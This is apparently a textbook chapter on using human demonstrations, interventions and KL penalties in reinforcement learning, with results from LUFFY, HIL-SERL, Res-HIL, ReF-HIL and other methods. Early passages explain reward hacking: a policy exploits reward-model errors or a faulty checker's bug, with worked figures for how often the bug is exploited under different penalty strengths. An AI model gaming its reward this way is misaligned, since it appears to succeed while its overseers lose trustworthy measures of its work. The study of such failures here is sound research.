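The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learner is rewarded for staying close to human behaviour because a model that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The task reward is unreliable here, so the demonstrations remain useful after the model has learned to imitate them.

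A fixed penalty also limits improvement. One alternative is to train for a while and then make the current policy the new reference. In the example with A and B, one round at β = 1 raises B's share from 10% to 15%, and ten rounds raise it to 94%, the same share as with β = 0.1 and the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with a matching schedule of shrinking β. The schedule did notably better than a fixed β, but resets did better still. According to the paper, this is because each reset keeps the model near responses for which the reward model has so far been reliable.

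Developers more often drop the penalty when they train models to reason, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that long reasoning takes the model far from its initial policy anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (May 2026) cites recent practice for setting β to 0.

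In experiments with reward only at the end, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a standard algorithm, GRPO, got worse during training without a KL penalty. But the learner started from scratch, and the penalty kept it close to its own recent policy. The result supports limiting the size of each update, not necessarily keeping the learner close to human behaviour.

### Mixing expert solutions into reasoning training

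GRPO has the model write several solutions to each problem. In a common version, each solution gets credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If every solution fails and earns 0, every credit is also 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LUFFY, which replaces one of the learner's eight attempts with a correct solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The demonstrator is therefore a program, and the method uses no KL penalty. If the learner's seven attempts all fail, the expert solution gets a credit of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every credit is 0, including the expert's. The demonstration therefore has less influence on each problem as the learner gets better at solving it.

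Simply adding the expert solution was not enough. The learner reinforced the parts it already found likely and neglected unfamiliar steps, so after a fast start it ended level with ordinary training. Yan and colleagues therefore multiply the update for each expert token by

0.1 / (p + 0.1)²

where p is the probability the learner gives the token. The factor is about 8 when p = 0.01 and 0.1 when p = 0.9.

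They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and three sets of other questions. The table shows average scores.

| Training | Mathematics | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an imitation term | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
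| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY scores 4.6 points higher in mathematics than reinforcement learning alone. The 6.4-point figure in the paper's summary compares LUFFY with previously published systems. On other questions, LUFFY is only half a point ahead. The clearest benefit came with a weaker model on hard problems, where the reward fell to zero under ordinary training but LUFFY kept improving.

The imitation term is the closest thing in this comparison to a lasting bonus for human-like behaviour, and training with it worked less well than training without demonstrations. Yan and colleagues blame rigid copying, which also made the model's solutions excessively long.

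*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline, trains the model to continue from the openings of solutions that its current policy didn't write. This method resembles Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, where a guide takes the first steps of an episode.

### Discriminators and fixed rewards

The bonus β log h judges only the action, even in a state that no demonstrator would have entered. Policy Optimization from Demonstrations, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2018, judges the state and action together. It trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The learner then receives

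r − λ log D(s, a)

A pair that looks human, with D = 0.1, receives a bonus of 2.30λ, while one that looks non-human, with D = 0.9, receives 0.11λ. The discriminator keeps training as the learner changes. If the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere and the bonus no longer favours any action.

This resembles adversarial imitation, except that the learner still receives the task reward. As with the KL penalty, a fixed λ can make the learner give up task reward to look more human. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) calls the method a heuristic and proposes alternating between updates that improve task reward and updates that move the learner towards the demonstrator's policy. In its tests, the demonstrator was a partly trained program.

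SQIL uses fixed rewards instead of training a discriminator. It stores each demonstrated step with a reward of 1 and each of the learner's own steps with a reward of 0, then trains on equal amounts of both. In the row of five squares, a move right from square 3 in the recording gets 1, while the learner's identical move gets 0. Once the learner behaves like the demonstrator, the average reward for that move is about 0.5, compared with 0 for a move that only the learner makes. Because Q-learning carries these rewards back to earlier states, the learner also has an incentive to return to the demonstrated path after drifting off it.

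*SQIL* (2019) reports better results than behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation, but does not prove that the learner will visit states as often as the demonstrator did. SQIL also ignores the task reward, so it rewards the demonstrator's mistakes as much as their good moves.

### Keeping the penalty or removing it

The formula for the best policy also gives a limit on how much task reward the learner can lose because of the penalty. If people choose the best action with probability h, a learner that always chose it would incur a penalty of β log(1/h). The learner always has that option, so it never gives up more task reward than that. In the example with A and B, the limit at β = 0.1 is 0.23, and the actual loss is 0.03.

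The possible loss is much larger for a long and unfamiliar strategy. A plan of 100 moves, each of which people would choose 10% of the time, incurs a total penalty of 230β. At β = 0.01, this is 2.3, more than the difference in reward between a win and a loss in StarCraft. The penalty therefore limits skill most where the best strategy differs from human play at many steps. It also suits reasoning training poorly, partly because one solution can contain thousands of tokens.

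Safety justifies a permanent penalty only in some cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies rewards from faulty automatic checkers, points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if cheating is rare under the reference policy and the total divergence is small.

Suppose people exploit a bug 0.1% of the time, and the bug earns a reward of 1 while honest work earns 0.5. The learner exploits it 0.16% of the time when the penalty weight β is 1, 13% when β is 0.1 and 96% when β is 0.05. A real improvement that was equally rare and earned the same reward would spread at the same rate, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the bug would suppress the improvement too. If demonstrators often behave unsafely, a learner that stays close to them will also behave unsafely.

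A lasting penalty for departing from human behaviour is easiest to justify when other people's expectations affect the result but the training reward doesn't capture them, as in Diplomacy. Even there, Diplodocus needed a strong penalty mainly to predict the other players, and only a very weak one to choose its own moves. If the task reward already measures everything that matters, as it nearly does for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, there is little reason to keep the penalty once the learner can find rewards by itself.

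## Training the value function on demonstrations

A learner can also train its value estimates on demonstrations, because its usual updates work on actions taken by anyone, as long as the recording includes the rewards. This leaves the task reward unchanged and doesn't require the learner to act like the demonstrator.

In 2002, Smart and Kaelbling's robot learned its value function while a person drove it. The demonstrations had much the same effect as better initial values, which the robot could correct with later experience.

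Schaal (1997) had already compared using demonstrations to train Q-values, state values, a policy, and a model that predicts the effect of each action. The demonstrations consisted of five successful pendulum swing-ups and 30 seconds of balancing a pole on a cart. In nonlinear tasks, such as the swing-up, demonstrations significantly sped up learning only for methods that used a model. When the dynamics were linear and the costs quadratic, every method benefited, and a robot arm with a learned model could balance a pole after a single trial of its own. The model probably helped more because the same physics governs demonstrated and undemonstrated movements, so a model carries over to new actions more easily than Q-values do.

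### Actions that nobody demonstrated

In a table of Q-values, an action that the demonstrator never took keeps its starting value. But training a neural network on one action also shifts its estimates for others, so the estimates for untried actions can take almost any value.

Suppose a network trains on the perfect demonstration in the row of five squares and correctly values moving right from square 3 at 0.9. The demonstration never moves left from there, and the network happens to value that move at 1.3. Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next square, so it now values moving right from square 2 at 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 instead of 0.81. The error then spreads to square 1, where moving right gets 1.05 instead of 0.729.

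A learner that practises will eventually move left at square 3 and start to correct the estimate. But while it trains only on recordings, it gets no data showing that the estimate is wrong. Better demonstrators can make this problem worse, because their recordings contain fewer bad actions for the critic to learn from.

### The margin loss

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, address this with an extra training loss on every demonstrated step:

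loss = max [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, demonstrator's action)

The maximum is over all actions a. The margin m(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. At square 3, the loss is (1.3 + 0.8) − 0.9 = 1.2. The loss is zero only when the value of moving left is at least 0.8 below the value of moving right. If moving right stays at 0.9, moving left must be at most 0.1.

The true value of moving left is 0.729, so the margin replaces an overestimate with an underestimate. The underestimate is useful at first because the learner begins by imitating the demonstrator. But the loss applies to the demonstrations throughout training. If the demonstrator had always turned left at square 3, the loss would keep pushing the value of left above that of right, even though the rewards showed that right was better. For the clumsy demonstrator, who went each way once, the two losses cancel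 as long as the values differ by less than 0.8, and the ordinary updates determine which is higher.

The method also uses ten-step returns, which add up the rewards received over ten steps and use an estimate only for what comes after. In the perfect demonstration, such a return reaches the goal, so square 1 gets its value of 0.729 after one pass instead of the four that one-step updates needed. But these returns also reflect the demonstrator's later mistakes. In the clumsy recording, the first move right from square 2 gets a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 instead of 0.81, because the detour delays the reward. Hester and colleagues therefore train on one-step returns too.

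"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" tested its method on 42 Atari games. A person played each game 3 to 12 times, and the network trained on those recordings before playing. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The network beat the person's best recorded score in 14 games. A network trained only to imitate the person scored lower than the person in every game. The method set a new record for deep reinforcement learning in 11 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

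When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss in two of the games, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Two earlier methods that only put demonstrations into the learner's memory also scored lower than the full method in both games.

### Replaying demonstrations on robots

A margin between separate actions doesn't suit a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) instead use the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the software draws training examples. They put the demonstrations in the buffer before training and never delete them. The software draws a step more often if the critic's last prediction for it was far off, and it gives demonstrated steps extra priority.

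The simulated tasks were to insert a peg, a hard drive, a plastic clip and a cable. A person guided a real arm by hand while the simulated arm copied it, and collecting 100 demonstrations for each task took 10 to 15 minutes. The learner with demonstrations received a reward only for completing an insertion, yet it outperformed one with a hand-tuned shaping reward and no demonstrations. It usually completed the insertion in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator.

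Vecerik and colleagues found that a single demonstration was enough to learn the clip-insertion task. This surprised them, since each demonstration contains only one rewarded step. But the replay buffer keeps that step, and repeated updates propagate its value back to the start of the demonstration. The method also worked on a real robot arm, though they report only two runs.

### Imitating only when the critic agrees

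Replay alone was not enough for longer tasks. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, using up to 100 demonstrations a person recorded in virtual reality. Learners that only replayed the demonstrations stopped after stacking part of the tower, because adding a block risked knocking down the ones already in place. With an imitation loss on the actor, they continued stacking.

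A permanent imitation loss would tie the actor to the demonstrator's mistakes, so Nair and colleagues add a filter. For each demonstrated state s and action a, the loss is

‖π(s) − a‖² if Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)), and 0 otherwise

where π(s) is the actor's own choice. The actor imitates only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action higher. With correct values, a learner that already moves right at square 3 would ignore a demonstration of moving left, since 0.729 is less than 0.9.

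With reward only for a finished tower, the method stacked three blocks 99% of the time, compared with 1% for a cloned policy and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Cloning a policy and then training it with reinforcement learning also reached only 1%, because updates from the untrained critic ruined the cloned actor almost immediately. For six blocks, the method needed a reward for each block placed and had to start some episodes partway through a demonstration. It then succeeded 32% of the time, but in only one training run.

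The filter sped up learning with three blocks and gave mixed results with more. It depends on the critic, which may be wrong about the actions it is judging. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to reach a target after a larger obstacle appeared in its way. Their alternative keeps the clone separate and lets it influence only the critic's targets, much as Imitation Bootstrapped RL does. The table shows average success over six training runs and gives a range where they tested two versions.

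| Demonstrations | Imitation loss | Filtered imitation loss | Separate clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, from a program | 0% | 17% | 83–100% |
| Human, stopping short of the target | 17% | 0% | 83–100% |
| Human, complete | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The filter failed to protect the learner here. However, a learner without demonstrations also reached 100%, so the task didn't need them. The ranking reversed when Sun and colleagues used complete scripted demonstrations and a tall box as the obstacle, with the plain imitation loss reaching 100% and the separate clone 17%. The experiments also compared whole algorithms, which differed in how they trained the critic, so the filter may not be the only cause of the failure.

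### Equal shares of human and new data

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) dropped both the imitation loss and the training before practice. Their method, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own experience. If a learner has 2,000 demonstrated steps and 98,000 of its own, sampling uniformly from all of them would mean that only 2% of each batch, on average, came from demonstrations.

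This alone often failed because the critic overestimated untried actions and its values grew without limit. Ball and colleagues prevent this with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the critic so that their combined size stays bounded. The output then satisfies

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where w is the list of weights in the critic's last layer. An untried action can still get too high a value, but probably not one far above anything in the data. Unlike the margin loss, this doesn't rank the demonstrator's action first, so the learner remains free to try others. RLPD also trains several critics and makes many updates per step.

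Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 tasks with ten runs each, and it matched or beat the best earlier method for each group of tasks. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball with only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD beat earlier work that used all 500 recordings, but it made no progress on any of the three tasks without layer normalisation. The exact share of recorded data mattered less, although an even split best balanced speed, stability and final performance.

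### Live corrections

Recordings that someone makes before training can't cover the particular mistakes a robot will make later. In Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. An operator collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them supplies the task reward, which is positive on completion and 0 otherwise.
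2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises and learns with RLPD, drawing half of each batch from the demonstration buffer and half from a second buffer of experience from practice.
4. When the operator intervenes with a 3D mouse, the corrected steps go into both buffers. The robot's own steps go only into the second.

Corrections therefore keep a large share of the training data even when they are rare. As the robot improves, the operator intervenes less often and more briefly.

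HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, though the true failure rate on each could still be as high as about 3%. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt. The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate a similar number of demonstrations and corrections but uses no reward.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
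| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The robots trained with reinforcement learning also averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt across all the tasks, compared with 9.6 for those trained by imitation. The discount factor makes reinforcement learning favor finishing sooner, while nothing in imitation learning favors going faster than the demonstrator.

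Corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard part. It still learned to flip an object in a pan every time, so demonstrations can be enough when one quick movement decides the result. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

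Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against having a person repeatedly take over from the robot for long stretches and finish the task, because this inflates the critic's estimates early in training. This is probably because the critic is trained on successes that follow states from which the robot itself would still fail. After a short correction, the robot continues the task itself, so the training data also reflects what it can do alone.

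### An intervention as a penalty

HIL-SERL learns from what the person does after taking over. The decision to take over is also informative, because it usually means the robot was doing something wrong. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, but it would do better to avoid the situation.

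RLIF gives a reward of −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step. This trains the learner to make interventions rare, so the person needs to recognise mistakes but doesn't have to correct them well. On simulated control tasks and a real robot, RLIF on average performed two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, with the largest gains when the expert was poor.

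RLIF has no task reward, so only the timing of a person's interventions defines success. If a robot keeps bumping into the wall at square 1 and nobody ever intervenes, it earns 0, the same as a robot that reaches the goal. The method depends on people intervening more often when the robot acts badly, and inconsistent timing would weaken the signal.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task reward and adds a smaller penalty to the three steps before an intervention. The last of these steps loses 0.05, and the two before it lose 0.03 and 0.018. Only the first two interventions in an episode count, so the total penalty is at most about 0.2, against a reward of 10 for success. The penalty isn't potential-based, but at this size it can hardly make failure preferable to success.

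Res-HIL also gives the robot less to learn. Most methods of this kind learn the whole task through practice, which *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes as a limitation of HIL-SERL and its successors. Res-HIL starts with a clone that never changes and trains a second network to correct it:

executed action = clone's action + correction

The correction to the clone's action starts at 0, so the robot begins with the clone's behaviour. When a person acts, the difference between their action and the clone's becomes a training example for the correction. The table shows final success rates after 20 minutes of practice on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others.

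| Task | Clone, 20 demonstrations | Clone, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Inserting a peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Iavorskaia and colleagues trained each learner three times, and the results differed by at most four percentage points. HIL-SERL was the faster method on the three insertion tasks, but it sometimes pushed the vent lid straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first. Those attempts counted as failures because they could damage the parts. Staying close to a clone can help when the reward doesn't fully capture how people want the robot to do the task.

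On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without direct training on the human's corrections, it reached only 20%. So the corrections contributed more than the timing of the interventions, at least on this task.

### A floor under the critic

An intervention shows that the robot's action was worse than the alternative, but not how much the alternative is worth. On a long task, the reward arrives only at the end, so the critic may undervalue good early actions for a long time. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human experience to set a minimum for these values.

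A separate set of critics learns from successful demonstrations, interventions in which the person finished the task, and failed attempts in which the person marked a state as unrecoverable. A reference policy learns to imitate the successful behaviour, favouring actions with higher estimated values. In each state s, the policy outputs a reference action a_ref, and these critics estimate its value, I(s).

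The robot's main critic then splits its own estimate into two parts:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + [ A(s, a) − A(s, a_ref) ]

The bracket is 0 for the reference action, so B(s) is the main critic's value for that action. The bracket shows how much better or worse any other action is. In states from successful human experience, training adds a penalty proportional to

max( 0, I(s) − B(s) )²

Suppose I is 0.66 at square 2, below the true value of 0.81 because the recordings contain detours. If B is 0.3, the penalty is (0.66 − 0.3)² ≈ 0.13, which pushes B up. Above 0.66 the penalty is 0, so B can continue to rise to 0.81 as the robot finds a better route. The floor works less well if I is too high, because the penalty then pushes B up even when the robot's own experience indicates a lower value. The unrecoverable states help reduce this problem, since both sets of critics learn that only further negative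 step rewards follow them.

Interventions affect A, the other part of the estimate. The software takes up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention and trains the critic to rate them below the reference action by at least the penalty for one step. Because this changes only A, a bad action doesn't lower the estimated value of the state.

### A region around human actions

The second part of ReF-HIL limits where the robot searches. A network learns a score H(s, a), which is high for actions close to those that people took in similar states. An action is inside the permitted region if

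H(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × H(s, a_ref)

Inside the region, the actor simply looks for the action with the highest Q-value and pays nothing for departing from the human's choice. Outside it, the critic's estimate gives way to

B(s) − c − ‖a − a_ref‖²

where c is the cost of one step. This is always below the reference action's value and falls with distance, so it steers the actor back towards the region. An untried action far from human behaviour can't look attractive just because the critic overestimates it.

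The size of the region depends on the data. The score for a single human action is a bell curve of width σ, which falls to 0.9 of its height at a distance of 0.46σ. If people acted in varied ways in the same state, the score falls more slowly and the region is wider. The agent cannot choose a better action outside the region unless new human actions extend the region.

### What ReF-HIL achieved

Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on five tasks, starting with 20 demonstrations for each. ReF-HIL first reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, not counting the training before practice. The table shows each final policy's success rate over 60 trials. SiLRI, which also learns from interventions, adjusts how strongly the robot imitates the human according to how uncertain the human's actions are.

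| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a power plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a two-branched cable | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

The floor and the correction of actions before interventions mattered most on the longest task, cable routing, where removing both cut success from 95.0% to 46.7%. After about five minutes of training, the critic's values for one successful run were off by an average of 0.136 with them and 0.648 without. The critic trained without them badly undervalued the early steps, which the floor was meant to prevent.

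Removing the region lowered success at cable routing by 18.3 percentage points but raised success at gear fitting from 95.0% to 100%. That is only three more successes in 60, but the robot also fitted the gear in about half as many steps. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that guided exploration helps little when a task needs only small adjustments, while the region can still exclude better movements.

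Another experiment added a constant imitation penalty inside the region. After about 70 minutes of cable routing, the robot with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and still needed a person for 11.3% of its steps. Without the penalty, it succeeded 90% of the time and needed no help. The reference policy, which only imitates, reached 65% in a separate run. This fits the earlier finding that a lasting imitation penalty can limit a learner's performance, but each version had only one training run, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

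The main results have a similar weakness. The margins of error that Luo, Wang and colleagues report come from three batches of trials with the same final policy, so they measure how reliably that policy works, not whether a second training run would produce one as good. Chance in the trials can't explain the 90-point gap in cable routing, but a difference like the one for the gear could easily disappear.

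### The disagreement over HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL's success rate was 100% in its own paper and between 0% and 16.7% in the ReF-HIL experiments. Differences between the tasks don't easily explain this gap. Picking up and inserting a power plug, as in the ReF-HIL experiments, is much like picking up and inserting a USB plug, which the trained HIL-SERL policy did successfully every time.

Training time probably accounts for part of the gap. HIL-SERL took 2.5 hours on the USB task, while ReF-HIL took about an hour at most to reach 90% success. The Res-HIL results support this explanation for long tasks, since HIL-SERL also failed at both cable tasks there after 45 minutes, and its own timing belt task took six hours. But HIL-SERL reached 94% success on the hard peg task within 45 minutes in the Res-HIL experiments, so short training time doesn't explain why it reached only 6.7% on the gear task.

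The comparison with HG-DAgger suggests that the experimental set-up had a large effect on the results. HIL-SERL did better than HG-DAgger on every task where the HIL-SERL paper compared them, but worse on every task in the ReF-HIL paper. Luo, Wang and colleagues used the public code and gave all methods the same demonstrations, but they had to adapt the code to a different robot. The robot's controller, the number of updates the computer could run and the operator's habits could all have put HIL-SERL at a disadvantage.

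The ReF-HIL results show that a robot can learn these five tasks in about an hour with 20 demonstrations and live help. The tests that remove one part at a time are better evidence for the floor than the comparison with HIL-SERL, because they keep the robot and most of the code the same. How far ReF-HIL improves on a well-tuned HIL-SERL with several hours of practice is still unknown.

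## When human input speeds learning and when it misleads

The operator's habits may partly explain why HIL-SERL did so well in one laboratory and so badly in another. Human input can go wrong in at least five ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Five faults

Demonstrations can mislead a learner when the demonstrator takes poor actions, such as always turning left at square 3, or acts inconsistently, such as turning left there half the time. The recordings may also leave out states that the learner later reaches. A robot may be unable to copy a movement that suits a human arm, or to see something that the demonstrator's choice depended on. Even good advice can do harm if it still influences the learner when the learner could do better alone.

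| Fault | What suffers most | What contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor actions | Total reward, while the learner copies them | Letting the task reward overrule the human |
| Inconsistent actions | Early performance | Following the human only where their actions agree |
| Unvisited states | Total reward, once the learner leaves the demonstrated path | New demonstrations or corrections during training |
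| Different body or view | Early performance | Recording through the learner's own controls and sensors |
| Bias that outlasts its use | Final performance | Fading the influence, or using a potential |

Earlier results fit this pattern. Random demonstrations slightly lowered DRoP's initial performance but hardly changed its final score, and in the 2011 soccer experiments the choice of demonstrator affected initial performance far more than final performance. By contrast, ReF-HIL's constant imitation penalty halved the robot's final success rate. A badly designed reward can also cause failure even when the demonstrations are good, and may explain why a robot lingers just short of completing its task.

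### Mistaken beliefs and careless choices

A demonstrator can choose badly because they are wrong about which action is best, or because they know the best action but choose carelessly. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) models these two causes separately. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a learning problem without states where the learner picks one of K actions in each round and receives a noisy reward.

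In their model, the demonstrator's belief about each action is its true value plus a random error with standard deviation 1/k, where k measures knowledge. The demonstrator then picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp( d × believed value )

where d measures deliberateness. At square 3, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729. A demonstrator with perfect knowledge moves right 70% of the time if d is 5, and 85% if d is 10.

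If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, there is an 11% chance that the demonstrator believes left is better. A demonstrator with that belief and a very high d moves left almost every time. Ten recordings of this mistake look as consistent as ten recordings of the correct choice. Hao and colleagues point out that a learner can estimate d from how varied the choices are, but can't reliably estimate k from a single task. The learner needs rewards to discover the mistake.

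Their main result limits the learner's regret, which is the reward it loses over T rounds compared with always taking the best action. The learner uses Thompson sampling: it keeps a probability distribution over the actions' values, draws one set of values from it in each round, and takes the action that looks best in that draw. For a learner that also draws the right conclusions from the demonstrator's choices, the expected regret is at most

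√( T n [ log n + ε log(K/ε) ] ) + C T ε

Here n is the expected number of different actions in the recording, ε is the probability that the best action is not among them, and C is the expected gap between the highest and lowest action values. With 20 actions and 1,000 rounds, the limit without demonstrations is about 245. If the recording narrows the choice to two actions and omits the best one with probability 0.001, the limit falls to about 42. If that probability is 0.05, the limit is 290, which is higher than without demonstrations. A recording is therefore most useful when it rules out many actions without ruling out the best one.

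The proof assumes normally distributed values and noise, and a learner that knows how the demonstrator chooses. In simulations with ten demonstrated choices, a learner that used the recorded rewards but ignored what the choices revealed gained only a little, however good the demonstrator was. The fully informed learner gained much more, especially from knowledgeable and deliberate demonstrators. It kept much of this advantage even with the wrong values of k or d.

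### Ruling out states

In a task with many states, advice can also save the learner from exploring whole regions. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. The learner starts with a guess G(s) of each state's optimal value, which could come from demonstrations. The main assumption is that every state's optimal value is at most c × G(s), for some factor c of at least 1. The proof also assumes fixed-length episodes, rewards between 0 and 1, and a table of states, each reachable at only one time step.

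The learner uses the guess to scale the usual bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, so it explores less where little reward is available. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at c × G(s). If an action would look worse than the best one even if every later state were worth its cap, the learner soon stops taking it, and so stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

The row of squares illustrates the idea, though it uses discounting and the theorem doesn't. Suppose the guess for square 2 is 0.6 and c is 1.5. Square 2 is worth at most 0.9, so moving left to it from square 3 is worth at most 0.81. Moving right is worth 0.9, so the learner can rule out moving left. With c = 2, the cap on square 2 rises to 1.2 and moving left might be worth 1.08, so the learner can't rule it out.

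A guess that barely rules out an action helps much less. The limit on how often the learner still tries that action grows with c²/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best action's value and the highest value the ruled-out action could have. Raising c from 1.5 to 1.6 shrinks Δ from 0.09 to 0.036 and multiplies the limit by about seven.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in mazes. The gain was large when the learner started in the middle of a double corridor, because the guess ruled out the half without the goal. The gain was smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Poor guesses slowed learning markedly in corridors, where few routes lead to the goal, but on an open grid only very poor guesses did much harm.

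The guesses in these tests were the true values multiplied by random factors, so they were noisy but covered every route, which human demonstrations may not. If a designer sets the guess to 0 wherever no demonstrator went, no value of c makes the cap high enough there, and the learner may permanently rule out the best route. Trying several values of c during training, the researchers' remedy when c is unknown, wouldn't help in this case.

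### Shortening the horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a guess of the state values to make the learner look less far ahead. They replace the task reward r and the discount factor γ with

reward: r + (1 − w) γ G(s′)  
discount factor: w γ

With w = 1, this is the original task, and with w = 0, the learner considers only its next reward and the guess for the next state. A common measure of how far a learner looks ahead is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Setting w to 0.9 reduces this to about 9 steps. The data a learner needs can grow with the square of this horizon or faster, so shortening it may save a lot of data.

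Unlike a potential, this change can alter which policy is best. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise w towards 1 during training, so that the learner eventually solves the original task. They also explain that a perfect potential may not speed up learning much, because the learner keeps its original discount factor and so still estimates distant consequences that the potential already reflects.

The guess needs to rank the states correctly, but its values don't have to be accurate. Following the clumsy demonstrator's behaviour is worth 0.613, 0.681, 0.756 and 1 from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. These values are mostly too low, but they rise towards the goal. A learner that looks one step ahead and uses them as its guess therefore moves right every time, whereas a clone of the demonstrator moves left half the time at square 3.

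A more surprising example uses a row of ten states. A small reward lies close to the start on the left, while the best policy goes right, through a penalty. One guess at the values came from a policy that moved at random, and another came from a short-sighted policy that earned more from the start. With w = 0.5, the random policy's values led to the best behaviour and the short-sighted policy's didn't, so a policy that performs better can provide values that are less useful for learning.

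### A guarantee that comes too late

Many of these methods eventually recover the best policy. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* that advice can't change the optimal policy as long as the learner eventually stops receiving it. But a real experiment ends after a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a shortcut leaves the demonstrated route and takes four moves, none of which the demonstrator made. The learner has mastered the route, and its value estimates on the shortcut still rank turning back as the best move. It picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time, so it makes each shortcut move with a probability of 2.5% and completes all four about once in 2.6 million passes. Over 10,000 episodes with one pass each, it has a 0.4% chance of ever completing the shortcut. A learner that always moved at random would complete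 it about once in 256 passes, though it might rarely reach the start of the shortcut.

Advice can also fail after a good start. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) used a program written by a language model as the demonstrator. The learner had to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room, with a reward only at the end. The researchers replaced one or two of the program's skills with random actions. Before practice began, they trained one group of learners on the actions in the program's successful runs.

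These learners started well, but their reward collapsed almost to zero between 500,000 and one million steps. After two million steps, most of those with one faulty skill had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7. According to Kadkol and Wong, the learners lost the copied behaviour through practice before they had found anything better. An experiment limited to 750,000 steps would have ended in the middle of this collapse.

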